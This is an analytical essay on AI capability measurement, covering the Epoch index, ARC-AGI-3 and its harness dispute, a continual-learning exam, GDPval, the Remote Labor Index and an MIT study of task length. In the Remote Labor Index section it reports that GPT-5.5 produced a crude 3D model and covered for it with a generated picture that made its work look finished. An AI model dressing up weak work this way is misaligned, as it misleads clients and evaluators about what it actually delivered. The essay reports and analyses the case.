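The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt to put models on one scale. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version that combined 39 benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and combining easy and hard ones allows comparisons over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the framework behind it. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

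$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. This S-shaped curve is a logistic function. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it flattens out toward 0% and 100%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch estimates them along with the slopes and abilities, using the whole table of scores.

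Suppose that a model's ability rises by 2 and that all the benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model's ability before the rise | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 above the benchmark's difficulty | 98% | 99.8% |
| Equal to the benchmark's difficulty | 50% | 88% |
| 4 below the benchmark's difficulty | 2% | 12% |

The model improved by the same amount in every row, with the odds of success rising by a factor of about 7.4. But if the middle row were a programming test and the bottom row a law test, it would look as though the developer had made great progress on programming and neglected law. A single rise in general ability can produce very uneven scores, so unevenness alone is weak evidence for separate abilities.

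A change in the order of models from one field to another is better evidence against a single general ability. Under the formula, a model with more ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's difficulty, as long as its slope is positive. Lee reports a violation of this in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch calculates separate indices for some fields, scaled to match the general one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. But on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the model with the higher general score may not be the better choice for writing software.

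The scale for ability and difficulty is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The rise of 2 in the example is in the formula's own units, not in points on this scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

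Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on October 23, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them at 166. Fable 5.1's score was two points higher than in Lee's comparison. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so scores can shift slightly even for models with no new data.

Score gaps of a point or two mean little. In data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, but its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and several rivals scored well inside that range. Epoch has since described a revised statistical method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

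The trend is clearer than the ranking. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score among models without such reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, found that the best score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. The two dates differ because the later analysis separates models by type, while the earlier one estimated when growth changed in a single series of scores.

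OpenAI's Astra, released in early September 2026, scored 166, close to the 165 or so expected from extending the trend of 14 points a year. If the index still corresponded to time horizons as it used to, that trend would mean time horizons were doubling about every four months. The correspondence may no longer hold, and developers can inflate their models' scores by training for the benchmarks in the index. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index would make these models look closer to closed models than they are.

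Errors in the tests also affect rankings. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of independent errors, but it can't remove an error that affects every benchmark in the same direction.

### Profiles with similar shapes

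In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues published profiles of six Google and OpenAI systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare their method to finding out how high an athlete can jump. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use without knowing the height of the bars, so they estimated the difficulty of 19,535 test questions on eight mental capabilities.

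Two language models used the researchers' rubrics to rate how much of each capability every question requires. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on each capability from its right and wrong answers. To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 test-takers with known capability profiles. The shapes of the estimated profiles correlated at 0.92 with those of the true ones, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it doesn't show that those assumptions hold for real systems.

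Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level, at 3.70 on the study's logarithmic scale, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.38. The other four models averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. Despite these differences, all six had similar strengths and weaknesses. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among each model's strengths, while all six were weak at planning, reasoning about actions, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight.

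A single general ability would produce this pattern of similar shapes at different heights, but it would not explain why the newer Gemini models pulled ahead by improving a lot at combining information and only a little in knowledge or language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, while the next best system scored 2.37. This lead matters for work because 410 surveyed employees gave planning some of the highest weights across nearly every activity.

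The similar shapes could partly come from the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level-4 demand on memory is as hard as a level-4 demand on social understanding. If the rubric for tracking objects is stricter than the others, every system will look weak there. The study has no human baseline, which would help settle this because people would show the same dip if the rubric caused it. Six systems are also too few to represent AI in general, and none was at the frontier by the time the study appeared.

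### Ranking models and comparing them with people

General scores also lack a human baseline. The ECI scale is fixed by two AI models, so a score of 166 shows that Astra is ahead of GPT-5 but not whether it is ahead of a competent lawyer. Adding people to the scale would not be enough. Suppose an ordinary adult solves 95% of a set of visual puzzles and 30% of a set of advanced chemistry questions, while a model solves 40% of the puzzles and 90% of the chemistry questions. The puzzle results imply that the adult has more general ability than the model, and the chemistry results imply the opposite, so giving each a single score cannot fit both sets of results.

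The formula could still work well for models, because they have more in common with one another than with people. Their developers train them on similar text, use similar techniques and try to score well on many of the same benchmarks. A weakness that all models share doesn't affect how they rank against each other, even if it leaves them far below people.

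## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

A model that passes a law exam may have worked out the answers, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions. Even if the training data doesn't contain the exam itself, it can contain so many worked solutions to the same types of problem that little in the exam is new to the model. To test how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, researchers have to write tasks unlike anything public, keep the scored ones secret, and make them depend on as little outside knowledge as possible.

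### Puzzles that models may have practiced

The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series that grew out of Chollet's 2019 puzzles and his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An easy rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people spend about 30 seconds on one of these puzzles and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that the foundation released in March 2025.

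Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data would include puzzles similar to most of the secret ones. As evidence, the foundation describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as arrays of numbers. The prompt didn't name the benchmark or give the color that each number stood for, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC puzzles do. Gemini's training data evidently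 included ARC material, which is to be expected because the benchmark has been public since 2019. The test doesn't show whether Google trained on lookalike puzzles, or how much any such training raised the model's score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

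Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and use different mechanics to make practice on the public games less useful.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a person completes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs 20 moves where a person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches human efficiency on the first three and then gets stuck earns 40%, while one that finishes all five in twice the human number of moves earns 25%. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the AI won a quarter of its games.

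Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished it. The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that somebody could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The number *h* is roughly the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but because of how the foundation chose *h*, the average had to be well below 100%.

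The best scores rose very quickly during 2026.

| When | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, no tools | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard harness | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a rescoring. The foundation first compared models with the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. Under the revised rules, Opus 4.6 moved ahead of Gemini, 0.50% to 0.40%.

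The foundation had wrongly expected the number of moves to keep separating AI from people even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run, which scored 99.9%, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Replays show the model writing down the rules it had inferred, along with coordinates and planned moves, in a compact notation of its own. The run was still expensive, at about $340 a game, while human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

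### Whether the harness counts

The two September scores come from the same model on the same secret games. The main difference is what the model could retain between moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's July analysis found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and began dropping the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning.

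OpenAI argued that the official setup made its models look worse than they were. The setup made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game from scratch on every turn, although OpenAI trains its models to build on earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as much output.

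The foundation excluded harnesses because they can contain their designers' intelligence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. One, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But TR87 isn't one of the three games it names as targets, so this harness may carry over to some new games and not to others.

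The disagreement has since narrowed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The Provider Adapter score seems better for judging whether AI competes with people, because the human testers could remember their recent thinking and a business using Astra can switch on the settings it uses. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. Scores from harnesses that let the model write and run programs are less comparable with the human results, because the testers had no such tools.

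Memory mattered more than extra thinking in these runs. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting would have left little private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. It also notes that a harness from Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so an older model with enough help could finish the games too.

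### How unfamiliar the games were

Secret test games can still be familiar to a model. Developers had known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since a preview in July 2025 and could have trained models on similar games. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, citing Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results from a model that had trained on similar games, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 5 was trained on. The same doubt applies to Astra, which was released after Opus 5.

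Models' early failures on ARC-AGI-3 may also have been partly due to trouble with its spatial grids. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test of discovering rules in games, rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. However, the copies were inexact because some of the puzzles only make sense spatially.

Practice and better spatial reasoning could each explain some of the rise from 0.50% to 99.9%. I would be surprised if they explained all of it, because Astra needed so few moves on games whose rules the foundation had kept secret.

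### The claim that Astra marks the arrival of AGI

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the news conference that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and said "it might be about this model". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the ARC Prize Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

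ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, whereas real work is often open-ended. The foundation still regards Astra as a step change, but it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and learning small games quickly meets only part of that definition.

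Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticized the way OpenAI reported its results. OpenAI altered several figures after publishing them, including Astra's rate of invented facts, which it changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back. Reuel and Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, saying that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. The criticism applies less to the ARC-AGI-3 result, which ARC Prize measured itself. The 99.9% was the highest score across six effort settings, but the lowest was 96.7%.

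Results on other tests were mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 61 on its general index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse than Sol on a version of GDPval, a test of office tasks. The firm replaced that index with a harder one the next day. Astra scored higher than its rivals on Epoch's index. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work but published no GDPval result for Astra. Brockman's claim therefore lacks the kind of evidence needed to meet his company's own definition.

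### Learning over weeks of work

The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, while a new employee keeps learning for months, picking up which clients want short letters and which records contain mistakes. Learning over time without losing earlier knowledge is called continual learning. Language models have trouble with it because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. A model can use something it found out days earlier only if the harness puts that information back into its input.

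Developers can do this by keeping a long history in the model's context (the text it works from) or by storing notes for it to look up. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes a harness that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions during a game, without changing the model.

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this approach on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, a chip team relies on an old processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes matter to the team, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers.

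An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and any levels it doesn't reach count as failures. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist averaging 27 items. The agents worked through all 120 tasks in a fixed order with frozen weights, but their harnesses could store notes from one task to the next. In one trial, they had a single attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category had gone wrong and could try once more.

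The best agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second, when it finished all five levels of 28 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, reached 33.2% with feedback. The main results don't include Astra, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems. They also cover only AI agents, so they don't show how many levels a professional would pass under the same rules.

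Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels in the second trial but only 23% of fifth levels. The drop could mean that the agent fails to build on its experience, but the rules of the exam could also produce it. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of its tasks. When each level's pass rate counts only the tasks on which an agent reached that level, the median across agents rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. This rise doesn't prove that the agents learned, because the tasks on which an agent reaches the fifth level are probably the ones that suit it.

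Automatic grading adds some uncertainty. Another AI agent graded the work and agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were independent, it would grade a 27-item checklist without error only about 42% of the time, and wrongly failing a single item is enough to fail an otherwise perfect submission. Its errors probably cluster, and many don't matter because the work would fail anyway, but the pass rates are less precise than the item-level agreement suggests.

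The harness made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues ran six models in two harnesses, and with feedback the average was 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better storage of experience may explain some of that gap, but the harnesses also differ in other ways, including that Hermes-Agent used nearly twice as much text. The median gain from feedback was 5.3 percentage points, which is equally hard to interpret because the agents also got a second attempt.

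Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the value of stored knowledge would require another experiment, in which the same agent repeats the exam with its notes wiped before every task. Without that experiment, nobody can tell whether carrying notes from task to task helped at all.

Stored notes and long contexts seem to make up for fixed weights over the length of a game. Astra learned the rules of dozens of games without any change to its weights, and its score rose sharply when the harness preserved more of what had happened. Whether the same holds over weeks of work is still an open question. Even the exam was short by that standard, because Opus 5 spent about 59 hours on all 120 tasks in the second trial, or half an hour on each. Much of what the exam's later levels require is also easy to store, since 88 of the 120 tasks refer explicitly to files from earlier levels, which an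 agent can reopen. What a lawyer learns from negotiating fifty leases is harder to capture in a note.

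## AI work compared with professionals' work by human judges

In three large studies, researchers gave AI systems work that people do for pay and asked experienced people to judge the results, regardless of how the systems had learned to do the work. By July 2026, the best AI system had matched or beaten professionals on about 85% of tasks in one study and 16% in another. These figures differ more because of the kinds of work the studies chose than because of the AI.

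### Office tasks with the names removed

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of office work. The test covers 44 well-paid occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, chosen from nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product the professional delivered. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The tasks take a professional about 7 hours on average, although half take 4 hours or less.

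The paper's scores come from 220 of the tasks. For each comparison, an expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which takes over an hour. In the first round, each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the AI's work as good as the professional's or better.

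The judging was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognized these habits could have guessed which work came from an AI, and nobody knows whether that would have raised or lowered the scores.

| Model | When reported | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 39% |
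| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | At GPT-5.5's launch, 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | At its launch, 2026 | 84.9% |

The last two figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Ties make up a sizable part of some scores. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting reached 71% with only 50% wins. They also point out that OpenAI had not said how many people judged each comparison in evaluations after the original study.

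GPT-5.5's 84.9% appears to be the latest official rate. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) switched to GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test by the firm Artificial Analysis that reports Elo scores, which rank competitors by head-to-head results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494, so under the usual Elo formula Sol should win roughly 81% of their contests. But as Brand and Burnham explained in February, the version of GDPval-AA at that time used an AI judge and no human work, so its scores don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

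GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on this version, by about 45 points, which means it would win about 44% of contests between the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, so Astra's lower score may partly reflect less effort.

### What the office judges rewarded

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results with the expert judges on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 had the best results on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude, which had the top score in the original study, was better at layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate at following instructions and doing calculations. They warn that the differences by file type may reflect other differences between tasks, because different occupations produce different types of file.

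Some of the formatting errors were easy to fix. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting them, it inspected its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The share of its PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Two experts comparing the same work agreed on which was better 71% of the time, so many individual wins and losses would change with a different judge. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of this noise, but not the effect of any preference most judges share, such as a liking for tidy slides.

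Work that lost a comparison was often still usable. The researchers asked other experts to rate a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts thought the AI's work was better than the professional's in 23% of these ratings, and acceptable but weaker in about half. They judged it unfit for use in about 29%, including 3% where they judged it catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

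GPT-5 won or tied 39% of its comparisons and lost about 61%. If the sample was typical, 29% of the losing work was unusable, which is about 18% of everything GPT-5 produced. A firm that only needed usable work could then have accepted the other 82% or so.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete whole projects. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work, along with the brief and files needed to do it. They collected 550 projects and kept 240. The freelancers reported that a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

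One project is to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover supplied by the client. Others involve producing floor plans, jewelry designs or music. The researchers excluded projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, as well as projects that an evaluator couldn't inspect in a web browser, which skewed the set toward design, video and sound.

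An AI system passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers tried detailed checklists first, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Unlike in GDPval, the evaluators know which work is the professional's, because they use it as the reference. They also spend much less time than GDPval's evaluators, 11.4 minutes on average.

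Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher rate may not mean the grading was more reliable, because nearly all the AI work was failing. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also audited every AI project marked as a success, which guards against undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

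In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had charged in total (1.2%). Across the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

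### The rise to 15.8%

Scores rose sharply over the following months. The last column of this table converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |

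The July scores appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still ranked Fable 5 first on July 23, 2026. All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5's score was at first slightly higher. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% on July 6, which corresponds to 35 passes out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explained that the testers had not evaluated the other 22 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5's rate on all 240 would have been between 14.6%, if it had failed all 22, and 23.8%, if it had passed them all.

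Neither the Center nor Scale Labs explains the change to 15.8%. Fable 5 may have later attempted the missing projects and passed three, which would bring it to 38 passes out of 240, but this is a guess. Fable 5 is well ahead of the other models whichever figure is used.

The harness also changed, which makes the rise harder to interpret. For the July scores, the testers ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, which programmers already use, and added a tool for working with graphical programs. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

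The leaderboard doesn't include a rerun of Opus 4.6 in the new setup, which would show how much of the improvement came from the setup. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of a stronger model, because the testers used the same kind of setup for both. But the budgets differed, with $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text, so the extra money didn't necessarily buy extra work.

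At these prices, a client might still prefer the freelancer. If every attempt used the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each success would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. Many attempts cost less than the limit, but checking which ones succeeded would add to the cost.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the testers built an agent to act as an automated judge. It opened the AI's work and the professional's in the appropriate programs, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The testers set its strictness so that it passed about 3% of the projects from four older systems, as human evaluators had. Then they tried it on two newer models.

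| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overrated the new ones. The Center for AI Safety thinks this happened because AI agents are still poor at using professional software, so the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it judges. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom but used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model and looking at its shapes.

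The critic could also have contributed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had revised their work until another AI agent approved it, and an AI judge may well favor work that another AI has approved. Testing the new models without the critic would show whether it made a difference. Either way, an automated judge tuned on weak systems can become unreliable on stronger ones, so people need to check its rising scores occasionally.

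### Thousands of written tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered far more kinds of work but asked for much less on each task. The MIT team took task descriptions from O*NET and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save a worker at least 10% of their time. GPT-5 then wrote specific scenarios for each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. The team collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

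The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

Ratings run from 1 to 9 and describe how a manager would view the answer. A 7 ("minimally sufficient") means the answer meets the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers received at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, with 49.8% of answers minimally sufficient.

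The best models improved steadily. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, they reached minimally sufficient quality about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. But the study estimated that, throughout this period, the longest tasks the models could complete with an 80% chance of success would take a person no more than about five minutes.

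The study had no human-written answers for comparison, so each judge relied on their own idea of an "average worker". Ratings also averaged almost exactly one per answer, so usually only one judge rated each answer.

### Testing whether progress is broad or abrupt

The study's title refers to two ways AI could spread through work. In a "crashing wave", AI succeeds at nearly all tasks below a certain length and fails at nearly all longer ones. As models improve, this threshold rises, and workers see tasks that AI couldn't do quickly become routine for it. In a "rising tide", success depends much less on task length and improves on most tasks at the same time.

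To distinguish them, Mertens and colleagues estimated how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

Here *p* is the chance that an answer is minimally sufficient, *T* is the time a person needs, and α sets the overall level of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and the slope β is how much that logarithm changes when a task becomes ten times as long. A steep negative slope suggests a crashing wave, and a flat one suggests a rising tide. The team estimated a slope of −0.27, compared with −1.08 using data from METR's tests of programming and research tasks.

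The next table shows what these slopes mean for two imaginary models that both succeed half the time on one-hour tasks.

| Time a person needs | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 57% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 43% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 37% | 10% |

The team also compared frontier models from 2023 and 2024 with those from 2025. The newer models did better on tasks of every length, and their performance changed with task length at almost the same rate. Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress on text-based work looks like a rising tide, and that governments and workers probably have several years to adapt.

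Errors in judging success could partly explain the flat slope. Suppose a judge gave the wrong verdict one time in five. A true success rate of 95% would then appear as 77%, and a true rate of 5% would appear as 23%, making a steep curve look much flatter. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, so an error rate of that size is plausible. The team did test whether errors in the reported times could explain the difference from METR's slope, and found that they would have to be implausibly large.

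The length limit is another reason for doubt. Computer and mathematical tasks in the study took people 20 hours on average, yet the AI had to answer each in no more than 700 words. For some of these tasks, judges may have been rating a good plan for the work when doing the work was the hard part. Most answers were well under the limit, which suggests that the limit rarely cut them short, but the study also required scenarios that a written answer could complete. On GDPval, which requires finished files, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, while success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with task length.

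The study also found that, at any given success rate, the length of task that models could handle doubled every 2.7 months. This result is easy to misread because the slope is flat. When length hardly affects success, a small improvement lets models handle much longer tasks. With METR's slope, which is four times as steep, the same improvement in the odds would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

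Their forecast for 2030 extends this improvement. The rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over five quarters increased the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.56. Four and a half more years at that pace would raise the odds to about 11.5, a success rate of 92%. The full model gives success rates of 88% to 97% for most tasks at minimally sufficient quality, depending on their length, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average person's.

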